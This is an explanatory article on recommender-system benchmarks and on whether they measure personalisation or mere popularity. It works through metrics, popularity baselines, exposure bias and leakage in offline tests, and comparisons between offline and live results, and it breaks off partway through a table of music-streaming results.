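# Personalisation or popularity: how to tell what a recommendation benchmark measures

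## What does it mean for a recommender to personalise?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large catalogue (films, songs, products, news articles) to show to a particular person. Online shops, streaming services and social networks use them. Castells and Jannach (2023) trace the modern kind to two research projects of the 1990s in *Recommender Systems*. Tapestry, an email filter at the Xerox PARC laboratory, used other readers' opinions of a message. GroupLens found people whose ratings agreed with a reader's and recommended the news items that those people had rated highly.

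A recommender that personalises should use what a person did before to choose better for that person. Researchers mostly check this on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases built from past data. A recommender can score well on a benchmark while ignoring the user, for example by ranking the bestsellers first.

### From past behaviour to a ranked list

In the usual formulation, a recommender computes a score f(u, i) that estimates how useful item i would be to user u, then shows the user the items with the highest scores. Castells and Jannach illustrate the input with a small table of star ratings that has two question marks for the recommender to fill in.

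| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

User 2 agrees with user 1 on both items they have in common and gave item 5 five stars, so item 5 seems a good recommendation for user 1. Recommending items based on the ratings of people with similar records is called collaborative filtering. But item 5 also averages 4.0 stars among the people who rated it, while item 4 averages 1.7. A program that ranked items by average rating, without using user 1's row, would therefore recommend item 5 too, so the recommendation alone doesn't show whether user 1's ratings were used.

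Real tables are far larger, mostly empty, and often contain no star ratings. *Yambda-5B* (2025), which introduces a large public dataset, separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and likes, from implicit feedback, such as clicks and skips. *Beyond the past* (2025) uses implicit feedback from the music service Deezer, where more than 4 million users produced nearly 900 million time-stamped listens in one year. Each listen covers at least 30 seconds of a track. Such data seldom record dislike, so an empty cell may mean that the user would hate the song or has never come across it.

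The user history is the part of the record that belongs to one user and that the model receives as evidence of taste. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a model learns its scoring function from the logged behaviour of many users. The model then ranks the items for each user by predicted score.

### How a test hides the target

The most direct test of a new recommender is to give it to some of a service's customers and compare them with the rest. That takes weeks and exposes people to versions that may be worse, so academic work relies mostly on offline tests, which use recorded data. Researchers train the model on one portion of the data and keep the other back for testing. In the leave-one-out design, which the dissertation *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) sets out formally, they withhold a single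 interaction per user. The withheld item, called the target, is the only right answer, and the model has to rank it against the rest of the catalogue or a sample of it.

*PMRecBench* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from Amazon clothing reviews and from MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. The earliest 70% of a user's ratings are the history, and the target is an item the user rated highly later. In the simpler version, the candidate list has 30 items, made up of the target and 29 wrong answers, called negatives, that the user never interacted with. Each case also includes a request in words and pictures, such as one for clothing with the pattern in a photograph. The user, request and candidate list together make up one query.

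There may be little evidence that a negative is wrong. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* that a missing review doesn't make an item a bad recommendation, since the user may never have seen it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the negatives in *APeB* from real shopping sessions instead. In each of the 5,648 cases, a person searched, browsed and bought something within half an hour, and the negatives are the products they viewed but did not buy. At least nine negatives in each case belong to the same category as the purchase. Negatives chosen to be as plausible as the target are called hard candidates.

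Two scores do most of the work. Hit@k is 1 if the target is among the first k items of the model's ranking and 0 if it is not; the average over all queries is the share of cases in which the model found the target. NDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also takes account of how high the target landed. With a single target the formula is short, as *SISA-Rec* (2026) gives it:

$$\text{NDCG@}k = \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}+1)} \ \text{ if rank} \le k, \ \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

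Suppose a model ranks ten pairs of shoes and the pair that the customer bought comes third. Hit@1 is 0, Hit@5 is 1, and NDCG@5 is 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. NDCG@5 would be 1 if that pair were first, 0.63 if it were second, 0.39 if it were fifth, and 0 if it were sixth or lower. With one target, NDCG@1 equals Hit@1.

What counts as a good score depends on the number of candidates. The simpler version of PMRecBench has 30, and a random ordering puts the target first one time in 30, so chance for Hit@1 is 0.033. Chance for NDCG@5 is 0.098. With only three candidates, chance for Hit@1 would be 0.33.

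### Dependence and accuracy

For measurement purposes, a recommender personalises if its output depends on the user's history and is more accurate as a result. Both conditions are necessary because each is easy to meet alone.

Lists can differ between people by chance alone. In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, Askour and Merimi (2026) had a language model recommend 25 products from a furniture retailer's catalogue, then repeated the run for the same customer, changing only the random seed. The lists had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all distinct items) of about 0.23, or roughly nine products in common out of 25. If two of these lists had gone to different customers, an observer might well have mistaken the difference for personalisation.

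The remedy is to measure the noise first. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments from 2012 and 2013 in which each real user's search was sent to Google or Bing at the same moment as identical searches from two fresh control accounts. The controls should have received the same page, so any disagreement between them was noise. Beyond that noise, 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing differed for real users. When the researchers built artificial accounts to find the cause, only being logged in and the location of the machine made a measurable difference, while search history did not. So a difference well above the noise may come from something other than the user's history, and it may not be an improvement.

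Predictions can also depend strongly and systematically on a user's history in a way that doesn't help rank items. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, examined a system in which one language model summarises a user's past reviews as a short profile and a second model predicts ratings from the profile and a description of the item. The profile accounted for 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings, but it acted mostly as an offset. Rewriting a profile from romance to crime raised the predictions for romance, action and crime titles by about the same amount. An offset cannot change the order of items, because if f(u, i) = a(u) + b(i), every user gets the ranking by b(i).

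The same system shows that a high score can be weak evidence of personalisation. It reached an NDCG@10 of 0.945 under its original protocol, which reorders items from the test set. Mamie and van den Bergh then hid one item that the user had liked among 99 that the user had never interacted with. The model ranked the liked item first for 1.5% of 200 users, where chance is 1%. A popularity baseline, which ranks items by their number of interactions and gives everybody the same ranking, did so for 6%. Matrix factorisation trained for ranking, an older form of collaborative filtering, did so for 13%, so the data did contain patterns a model could learn.

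On the simpler version of PMRecBench, ranking clothing by popularity gave an NDCG@1 of 0.202, while SASRec, a well-known model that reads the user's history in order, got 0.155. For films, SASRec did better, with 0.413 against 0.230 for popularity. Someone who saw only the clothing results could conclude that users' histories are worthless for recommendation. Someone who saw only the popularity score of 0.202, which is six times chance, could mistake ranking by popularity for personalisation.

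Popularity seems to be a poorer substitute for personalisation in live use. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) treat popularity as the best algorithm available without personalisation. They estimate that Netflix would lose 12% of its engagement by switching to it, and 16% by switching to random recommendations. Netflix did not actually make the switch. The figures come from a statistical model of viewers' choices, which the researchers checked against a randomised experiment.

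### The gain from history

The obvious way to test both conditions at once is to run the model twice, with and without the history, and subtract:

$$\text{gain from history} = \text{score with the user's own history} - \text{score with no history}.$$

The no-history baseline is a run without the user's history. The request, candidates and metric must stay the same as in the run with the history. *ReRec* (2026), which presents a recommendation assistant built on a language model, includes an example. The model ranks the target and three negatives that also satisfy the request, once from the request alone and once from the request plus the history. Adding the history improved the results across the categories and domains tested.

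"No history" can mean hiding users' histories only at test time or also training the model without them. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a related task in which a model assigns a news article to one of 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the same user. With the user's own history, the model was right 79.4% of the time. When the researchers hid the history at test time, accuracy fell to 74.5%, so the history appeared to add 4.8 points. But a model trained without histories reached 77.1%, which reduces the gain to 2.3 points. The first model did worse than this when its history was hidden because it had never learned to classify articles without one. The larger figure is a fair measure of how much that model relies on the history, but the smaller one is a better measure of whether histories are worth having.

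A positive gain does not show whether the history had to be this user's. The history swap tests this by replacing it with another user's history.

### Shortcuts

Without a user's history, a model has to use some other cue to find the target. Any cue that works without evidence of that user's tastes is a shortcut, and popularity is the best-known example.

Item quality is another, because well-rated items tend to get good ratings from the next person too, as item 5 in the small table would. A user's habit of rating high or low helps whenever the test asks for a predicted number of stars. This habit comes from the user's own record, but it doesn't show which of two items the user prefers. Tan and colleagues tried both on 1,000 records from Amazon reviews and found that simple averages of a user's or an item's past ratings predicted the stars at least as well as methods based on language models.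 Matching the request is enough if only one candidate has the stripes that the user asked for, and Zhang and colleagues warn that randomly drawn candidates may reward this. A language model can also rely on general plausibility, which is what it can guess about most people in a given situation. *PRIME* (2025), on personalising language models, lists commonsense reasoning and popularity as ways to answer without any history. Finally, a model may have memorised the test data if its training text included a public dataset such as MovieLens-1M.

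### One hundred purchases

An invented example shows how popularity can hide what a test is supposed to measure. A shop sells nine items. Of 100 test purchases, 60 are of item A and the other 40 are of eight niche items, five each. Each time, the recommender picks one item to show from the same nine, with no request from the shopper.

| Recommender | Found among 60 purchases of A | Found among 40 niche purchases | Hit@1 |
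|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Model X | 50 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Model Y | 25 | 30 | 0.55 |

Model Y has the lowest Hit@1 of the three, below even the simple popularity baseline. Yet it correctly predicts three quarters of the niche purchases, compared with half for model X and none for the baseline. The trade-off is that it recommends something else to 35 of the buyers of A.

Both models must be using the histories. Without them, all 100 cases look alike, and no recommender can expect to score above 0.60. Suppose a recommender ignored the histories, showed A at the same rate that model Y correctly shows it to A's buyers, and otherwise picked a niche item at random. It would correctly predict about three of the 40 niche purchases, while model Y predicts 30. A recommender can therefore personalise and still lose to the popularity baseline, so "beats popularity" is a poor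 definition of personalisation, even if it is a sensible requirement for a product.

The gain from history is not enough by itself to fix the comparison. If model Y picks among the nine items at random when it has no histories, its Hit@1 drops to 0.11 and its gain is 0.44. If it shows A to everyone instead, its no-history score is 0.60 and its gain is minus 0.05, although it is the same model and still gets 55 hits with histories. A large gain may come as much from a weak baseline as from good use of the history (the news articles showed a milder version of this), so reports should give the popularity baseline alongside the gain.

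### The other "popularity bias"

Much of the literature uses the phrase "popularity bias" for a different problem. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition. Most often the phrase means that recommenders show popular items too much, in some definitions more than even their popularity would justify. The concern is that users discover less, lesser-known artists and sellers stay unknown, and the extra clicks on popular items feed into the next round of training. The survey describes a field test at a North American retailer in which a recommender increased sales of niche items but increased sales of popular items more, making sales less diverse overall.

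Other papers use the same words for the lopsided data that recommenders learn from, or for metrics that favour algorithms which recommend popular items. Only this last meaning concerns measurement. Over-exposure is a fault in what people see, and the way to fix it is to change the recommender. That won't fix a benchmark that rewards popularity, because the fault is in the test.

The nine-item shop illustrates that over-exposure and personalisation are separate properties. A recommender could show A to 60 customers and each niche item to five, in line with sales, but pick the customers at random. It would over-expose nothing and have an expected Hit@1 of 0.38, but it would not personalise. Model X, which does use customers' histories, may well over-expose A. If it shows A to the 20 niche buyers whose purchases it misses, A appears 70 times against 60 sales.

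## Why do tests on past data reward popular items?

An offline test can count only the choices people made, and people choose among the things they have come across. A film on a streaming service's front page has many more chances to be chosen than an equally enjoyable film that hardly anyone has heard of. How often an item appears in the data therefore depends on both its appeal and its exposure (how many people come across it), and the test rewards both.

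### From liking to a recorded hit

Take two films. Of all users, 30% would like film A and 80% have come across it, while 60% would like film B and 10% have come across it. Suppose that coming across a film has nothing to do with taste, and that everyone who comes across a film they would like watches it and leaves a record. Then

$$P(\text{recorded choice}) = P(\text{would like it}) \times P(\text{has come across it}),$$

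which gives 24% for A and 6% for B.

| Per 1,000 users | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Would like it | 300 | 600 |
| Have come across it | 800 | 100 |
| Like it and left a record | 240 | 60 |
| Would like it but never came across it | 60 | 540 |

A scores four times as high as B on the test, although twice as many people would like B. When B is in the candidate list for any of the 540 people in the last row, it counts as a wrong answer because there is no record of them watching it. Yet a recommendation could help these people most. Showing B to everyone would introduce 540 people to a film they like, compared with 60 for A.

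Gaps in the data would do less harm if they were spread evenly. If 10% of users came across each film, A would have 30 records and B 60, and B would rightly come first. Statisticians call uneven gaps "missing not at random", meaning that the chance that a rating is missing depends on the item, or on what the person would have thought of it.

A popularity baseline benefits from this without any information about taste or exposure. It counts the records in the training data, where A leads four to one, and ranks A first. The test records come from the same users and the same front page, so A leads there too. Models that use user histories learn from the same imbalance, and part of their score can come from it. The service's own recommender can widen the gap. Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023) point out in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline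 Metric* that some items have more interactions only because the recommender showed them to more people.

### What the split changes

Suppose researchers put a random 80% of these records into the training data. A then has 192 records for training and 48 for testing, and B has 48 and 12. Apart from sampling noise, a random split preserves the ratio between items, so the items with the most records in the training data also have the most in the test data.

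A random split also hides how popularity rises and fades. A song that took off in June has records in both the training and test portions, so a model predicting a choice made in March can use the song's later success. *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022) describes this problem for the popularity baseline. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) describes it for collaborative filtering, which infers a person's taste partly from records that other people left after the choice being predicted. Leave-one-out tests usually have the same leak, even when they withhold each user's latest choice, because users' latest choices fall on different dates. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting datasets, reports leakage for 89% of the targets under leave-one-out on Diginetica, a set of online shopping sessions.

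*Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) cites a survey of 85 conference papers from 2017 to 2019 in which these designs, random and leave-one-out splits, made up 82% of cases. It also cites evidence that leaked future data can lower a model's accuracy as well as raise it. For instance, an all-time bestseller list may lose accuracy by including items that did not exist when the user chose. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) concludes that, overall, models tested this way face a somewhat easier problem than they would in production.

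A fixed cut-off date, with everything earlier used for training and everything later for testing, stops the leak but doesn't correct for unequal exposure. If 80% of people still come across A in the month after the cut-off and 10% come across B, the new records again favour A four to one. A cut-off does penalise items that have gone out of fashion, but a baseline that counts only recent records can largely avoid that penalty.

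### When the crowd is a good guide

In the example, taste had no influence on which films people came across. In reality, people search for things they expect to like and get tips from friends. Cañamares and Castells (2018), in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, worked out how much this matters. For a single recommendation, precision is the share of users for whom it is right. True precision counts the recommendation as right if the user likes the item, while observed precision also requires the test data to contain the user's rating. They compare ranking items by popularity, meaning the number of positive ratings, with ranking them by average rating, meaning the share of an item's ratings that are positive. Both rankings are the same for every user, except that they leave out items the user has already rated.

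Suppose first that the chance of a rating depends only on whether the person likes the item. Of all the rankings that ignore the user, popularity then has the highest precision, both observed and true. For example, if half of the people who would like each film eventually find and rate it, A gets 150 positive ratings and B gets 300, so counting positive ratings puts B first.

Now suppose that items differ in exposure regardless of taste, as when marketing budgets decide what people hear about. This is the case in the original example. Average rating then gives the best true precision, while popularity gives the best observed precision, or very nearly. If the people who disliked the films had left ratings too, A would have 800 ratings, 30% of them positive, and B would have 100, 60% of them positive. Average rating would put B first, while popularity would put A first. Popularity stays close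 to the best true ranking if appeal varies far more between items than exposure does, but it does no better than a random order if exposure varies far more.

Most real data mix the two cases, so any outcome is possible. Cañamares and Castells drew 10,000 random settings of the underlying probabilities for a catalogue of 3,700 items. Averaged over these settings, ranking by popularity looked optimal by observed precision, and ranking by average rating looked barely better than random. By true precision, ranking by average rating was ahead, and ranking by popularity was only just better than random. These results give every combination of probabilities equal weight, although some combinations are presumably more common than others in practice.

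To test the theory, the researchers needed people's opinions of music that those people had not chosen. They drew about 1,000 tracks at random from Deezer's catalogue and recruited about 1,000 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each person listened to about 100 randomly assigned tracks and said whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before. The roughly 100,000 answers about liking give an estimate of true accuracy. Keeping only the tracks that people already knew recreates an ordinary dataset. The researchers could also simulate different patterns of who had heard which tracks.

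| Ratings given to the recommender | Popularity by observed accuracy | Popularity by true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All randomly assigned tracks | Clearly better than random | Not measured separately |
| Only tracks people had really heard before | Clearly better than random | Slightly worse than random for the first item |
| As above, with exposure levels shuffled between tracks | Far ahead of average rating | Better than random, behind average rating |
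| As above, with exposure depending only on liking | Better than random | Better than random |

The second row is closest to a normal benchmark, and its popularity baseline did slightly worse than picking at random. This is probably because a recommender leaves out what the user has already rated, so it recommends a famous track only to people who have not yet come across it. Suppose 30% of people would like a song, and 90% of them have heard it, compared with 40% of everyone else. Of the people who have not heard it, only about 7% would like it, well below the 30% of people overall.

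The distortion also affected personalised models. Cañamares and Castells tested two versions of a collaborative filtering method. The version that favours popular items had the higher observed accuracy, but the version that favours well-rated items had the higher true accuracy, so a researcher with only the usual data would have picked the less accurate one. The data came from paid participants judging random, mostly unfamiliar tracks, so the size of the effect may well differ on a real service.

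### A perfect recommender can lose

In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian and Ekstrand (2020) asked how an offline test would score a recommender that is never wrong. No such recommender exists, so they simulated users. Their program first generated the set of items each user likes, then selected which of those items the user consumed. They tuned it to produce data resembling three real datasets: MovieLens-1M, Amazon ratings of digital music, and purchases on the games platform Steam.

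They varied their assumptions about what users like and which of those items they consume. A user's tastes for different items were either independent or, as collaborative filtering assumes, correlated. Users consumed either a random selection of the items they liked or a selection weighted towards items that many people like. The researchers then withheld 20% of each user's consumption records and scored lists of 50 items twice, once against the withheld records and once against the user's complete tastes. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

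The perfect recommender cannot score below the popularity baseline when both are judged against users' complete tastes. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it beat the baseline on the withheld records, when consumption leaned towards popular items. Recall is the share of a user's withheld items that appear in the recommended list, and reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first withheld item in that list.

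| Simulated data | Precision | Recall | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, unrelated tastes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MovieLens, correlated tastes | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Amazon music, unrelated tastes | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Amazon music, correlated tastes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steam, unrelated tastes | 100 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Steam, correlated tastes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

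The test picks the right winner most of the time. But Tian and Ekstrand consider the row for Steam with unrelated tastes the most realistic, because inactive users had not been removed from the Steam data and the model with unrelated tastes fitted that data best. In that row, the perfect recommender won on recall in only 5 of 100 runs and never won on reciprocal rank. The zeros for MovieLens deserve less weight because the model with correlated tastes fitted the MovieLens data better.

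For example, a user might enjoy any of 500 games, but the test data contain only ten of them. A perfect recommender would list 50 games she would enjoy, but it would be no more likely to pick the ten in the test data than the others, so on average it would include one of them. Its measured precision would be 0.02, even though its true precision is 1. A list of 50 bestsellers might include three of the ten, because people's purchases cluster on bestsellers, even if she would dislike half the list.

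In the simulation, measured precision and reciprocal rank were generally too low, and they fell further below the truth for the perfect recommender than for the popularity baseline. The measured gap between the two could therefore be wrong even when their order was right. Sparse data can also cause mistakes without any bias towards popular items. With unrelated tastes on MovieLens and a purely random selection of records, the perfect recommender won on recall in only 58% of runs. The simulated users never consume anything they dislike and like all their favourites equally, so these percentages show that the failure can happen but are a poor guide to how often it does.

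### Offline winners in live use

Few studies compare offline and live results, because academic researchers largely lack access to live testing, as *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes. Most of these studies come from news sites and shops.

The starkest example is from the Swiss news site swissinfo.ch. In *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014) found that recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline and the worst one live. A method that tracks what the reader does during a visit raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click, by up to 35%.

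In *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) offer an explanation besides exposure. They computed offline accuracy from a log of people browsing without a recommender, so every target was an article the reader had found unaided. Predicting such an article counts as a hit even though recommending it would have changed nothing. This is clearest for popular stories, which people have usually already seen elsewhere.

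A more recent test at the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet had a milder outcome. In *ZoRRO*, Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues (2026) compared their simple recommender of the same name with a neural network called NRMS and a popularity baseline, first offline and then for six days on the live site in November 2024. The offline measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks an article the reader clicked above one they didn't.

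| Recommender | Offline AUC (chance is 50%) | Live click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| ZoRRO | 63.8% | 4.19% |
| NRMS | 62.5% | 4.33% |
| Popularity | 59.7% | 2.96% |

Popularity came last in both the offline and live tests. Its offline score was close to that of another neural network, LSTUR, at 59.8%, but in the live test it drew about 30% fewer clicks than either personalised method. The ranking of the two personalised methods also reversed between the tests. All three live versions chose from the same 250 popular recent articles, so the experiment measured what personalisation adds when the articles have already been selected for popularity.

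Kasalický and colleagues ran live tests on four retailers and a video streaming service, with five versions of one algorithm on each. The version with the best ordinary recall offline also had the best live click-through rate in 12.9% of comparisons, compared with the 20% expected from choosing at random. With only five services, the shortfall may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support using ordinary recall to choose between versions.

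Offline scores do sometimes predict live results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) split the traffic of the German online shop OTTO into five groups and gave each a different setting of the same model. Over 26.5 million impressions, a 1% increase in offline recall came with a 0.9% increase in click-through rate. The five settings probably favoured popular items to a similar degree, so any resulting distortion in their recall scores would mostly cancel out when they were compared. It is harder to use recall to compare a popularity baseline with a model that finds obscure items, because the two differ in how much they favour popular items.

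A compromise between the two kinds of test is to ask a small group of users about far more items than they would normally rate. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used two datasets of this kind to check how ordinary tests rank about 100 model configurations. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. With the MovieLens film data split at a fixed date, the highest tau was 0.43, so the two rankings put roughly seven in ten pairs of models in the same order. The model that ranked first on the fuller data ranked 40th in one of the ordinary tests that agreed better with that data. For short videos from KuaiRec, tau was negative under every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59.

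Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate the cause, so their results can't be attributed to popularity alone. On KuaiRec, they treated the share of a video that people watched as a rating and split the data without regard to time. The MovieLens result still shows that a clean cut-off date doesn't by itself make an offline ranking trustworthy.

### What popularity earns

Popularity can still be a useful signal. In the Deezer experiment, every track had about the same number of randomly chosen listeners, and ranking by positive ratings still clearly beat a random order, because some tracks please more people than others. When people find things through searches, friends or a decent recommender, what they come across also partly reflects their tastes.

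Live tests support this too. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2025) review two decades of experiments on news sites in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*. At Forbes.com, the best of 20 models beat a baseline of recently popular articles by 37% in click-through rate, but the researchers reported that such baselines were not easy to beat. In NewsREEL, a competition in which teams supplied recommendations to real news sites, simple strategies based on popularity and recency were often competitive. The organisers' baseline recommended whatever other readers had requested most recently, and *Benchmarking News Recommendations* calls it simple but powerful. These baselines track current popularity, which in news is a fresher signal than an all-time count.

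Correcting for popularity can also go too far. Kasalický and colleagues gave less credit for hits on popular items and respected the order of events. With a moderate penalty, the offline winner was also the live winner in up to 34.3% of comparisons, and stronger penalties did worse. They chose the moderate penalty after seeing the live results, so 34.3% is probably optimistic. Still, if popularity only distorted the results, the strongest penalty should have worked best.

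A log contains only the product of appeal and exposure. If a film has 240 records per 1,000 users, it could be that 30% of users would like it and 80% have come across it, or that 80% would like it and 30% have come across it. Researchers cannot tell which from the counts alone. They need outside information, such as ratings of randomly assigned items, to find out how much of a popularity score is due to appeal rather than exposure.

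Even if everyone had come across both films, a recommender's score would not be evidence of personalisation. B would collect 600 records and A 300, and a recommender that showed B to every user would get all its hits without using anyone's history.

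## How well can a recommender score while ignoring the user?

The simplest way to find out is to run a recommender that ignores the user, usually a popularity baseline, on the same test as the personalised model. If the baseline finds the target in 40% of cases and the personalised model finds it in 42%, using people's histories has added only two percentage points. A weak baseline exaggerates this gain, and researchers often put far less work into the baseline than into the model.

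### Popular when?

In *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020) examined how researchers compute this baseline. They sampled 12 papers from leading conferences, all using MovieLens film ratings, and six open-source toolkits. Many of the papers barely define the baseline. The toolkits rank items by their number of interactions in the training data, a method usually called MostPop.

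Under a random or leave-one-out split, those counts cover the whole period of the dataset, including the time after the user's choice. Take four invented films and their monthly numbers of ratings:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 60 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 130 |
| Film B | 0 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 5 | 110 |
| Film C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 90 | 160 |
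| Film D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

Three users make their last choices at the end of February, April and June. The baseline's top recommendation depends on which ratings it counts.

| Ratings counted | End of February | End of April | End of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six months (MostPop) | C | C | C |
| Everything so far | A | A | C |
| Latest month only | A | B | C |

MostPop recommends C to all three users, but two of them chose before it came out, so those two recommendations cannot be hits. Counting only the ratings so far avoids recommending C before its release, but at the end of April it still ranks A first because of ratings from January and February. Counting only the latest month's ratings ranks B first instead. If each user chose the most popular film at the time, MostPop would find one of the three targets, counting the ratings so far would find two, and counting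 the latest month's would find all three. None of these methods uses any user's history.

Ji and colleagues tested two baselines of this more timely kind. RecentPop counts the ratings from the month before the user's choice. DecayPop looks back six months and gives recent ratings more weight:

$$\text{DecayPop score} = \sum_{m=1}^{6} e^{-m} \times (\text{ratings in month } m),$$

where m = 1 is the latest month. That month carries about 63% of the total weight, so the two methods tend to produce similar rankings.

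The data came from MovieLens-20M, which covers 1995 to 2015. The researchers withheld each user's last rating and tested on the 29,431 withheld ratings from the final five years.

| Baseline | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| RecentPop | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.044 |
| DecayPop | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.044 |

RecentPop, which recommends last month's most popular items to every user, beat MostPop by 70% to 83%, depending on the measure. The choice of test period probably widened the gap, because MostPop's counts include 15 years of ratings from before the first test case. Even so, a personalised model that beat MostPop by 50% on this test would have done worse than RecentPop.

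*A Task-Centric Perspective on Recommendation Systems* (2025) also argues that a popularity count needs both a date and a length of time, since people talk about the top-selling books of last week or last month. *RecNextEval* (2026), a newer evaluation tool, makes such counts easier to arrange. It releases data to the recommender one time window after another along a single timeline, so a popularity baseline can recount at every step without access to later records.

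### Light and heavy users

Popularity also predicts some users' choices better than others'. Ji and colleagues took 23,934 users whose first rating fell in the same five years and sorted them into ten groups by how many films they had rated. For each user, they measured the share of rated films that were among the 200 most popular at the time of the rating. Random picks would have given a share below 1.5%. The actual share was typically 30% to 60% among users with 35 to 58 ratings, and lower among those with many hundreds. DecayPop was most accurate for the lightest users, who had rated 20 to 34 films. The researchers concluded that light users tend to choose popular films, while film lovers tend to follow their own interests.

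This is partly because people who have rated 1,000 films have already rated most of the famous ones, so their next film is unlikely to be famous whatever their tastes. MovieLens also excludes anyone with fewer than 20 ratings, so even the lightest users here are fairly keen. But the result means that the score from recommending popular films depends on which users are tested. Leave-one-out gives each user one test case, and most people are light users, so most test cases come from the users whom popularity predicts best.

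### Elaborate models that lost to simple ones

Researchers knew well before 2020 that this baseline was strong. In *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks* (2010), Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin found that a naive method without personalisation could almost match sophisticated algorithms. A very small number of popular items skewed the results, so they also ran the test without the most popular items.

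In the nine-item shop from the first section, dropping the 60 purchases of item A from the test would move model Y from last place to first. But the trimmed test has its own bias, because a recommender that never showed A would score no lower for it, even though most customers bought A.

In travel, the bestsellers go first and may be unavailable to later customers. Cremonesi, Garzotto and colleagues studied this situation in *Recommending without Short Head* ("short head" means the few most popular items). They found evidence that personalised recommendations may become more useful as the bestsellers sell out.

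By the late 2010s, most new recommenders were neural networks. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 of them from four leading conference series and could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They reran those seven experiments with simple baselines added, trying 35 settings for each tunable baseline. Six of the seven neural models often did worse than a simple baseline. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found the same for 11 of 12 models.

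Most of the simple methods that won were personalised. Some, for example, recommended items similar to those in the user's history. On one dataset, though, recommending the most popular items beat every other method. The table gives Hit@10 for the experiments with Collaborative Memory Networks (CMN), a neural model.

| Dataset | Popularity | Best simple personalised method | CMN |
|---|---|---|---|
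| Epinions (consumer reviews) | 0.664 | 0.437 | 0.495 |
| Pinterest (saved images) | 0.275 | 0.865 | 0.855 |
| CiteULike-a (scientific papers) | 0.278 | 0.894 | 0.891 |

The original CMN experiments left out the popularity baseline, so CMN looked like a clear success on Epinions. Interactions on Epinions are much more concentrated on a few items than those on CiteULike-a. The Gini index, which is 0 when all items have equally many interactions and approaches 1 when a few items have nearly all of them, was 0.69 for Epinions and 0.37 for CiteULike-a. On Epinions, CMN also recommended items that were on average 8% to 25% more popular than those the other personalised methods recommended. It may therefore have outscored them by favouring popular items more. On the other two datasets, the popularity baseline scored far lower than the personalised methods, so a good score there is hard to explain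 by popularity alone.

The popularity baseline also beat the SpectralCF model on every measure on two datasets, HetRec (films) and Amazon Instant Video. On MovieLens-1M, SpectralCF at first appeared to be about 50% better than the best simple method in recall over the first 20 items. That result relied on a data split published by SpectralCF's developers, in which the popularity of the test items was very unlike what a random split would produce. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, the popularity baseline was ahead on five of six measures, mostly by small margins, which helped expose the faulty experiment.

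### Newer data and language models

All of those popularity scores came from plain counts. More recent experiments show what happens when the baseline follows trends. *Yambda-5B* includes both MostPop and DecayPop in its tests on music streaming, which use 300 days of data for training and one later day for testing. These are the NDCG@10 scores for a million users:

| Method | Predicting likes | Predicting listens |
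|---|---|---|
| MostPop | 0.0026 | 0.0175 |
| DecayPop | 0.0165 | 0.0271 |
| iALS (matrix factorisation) | 0.0052 | 0.0388 |
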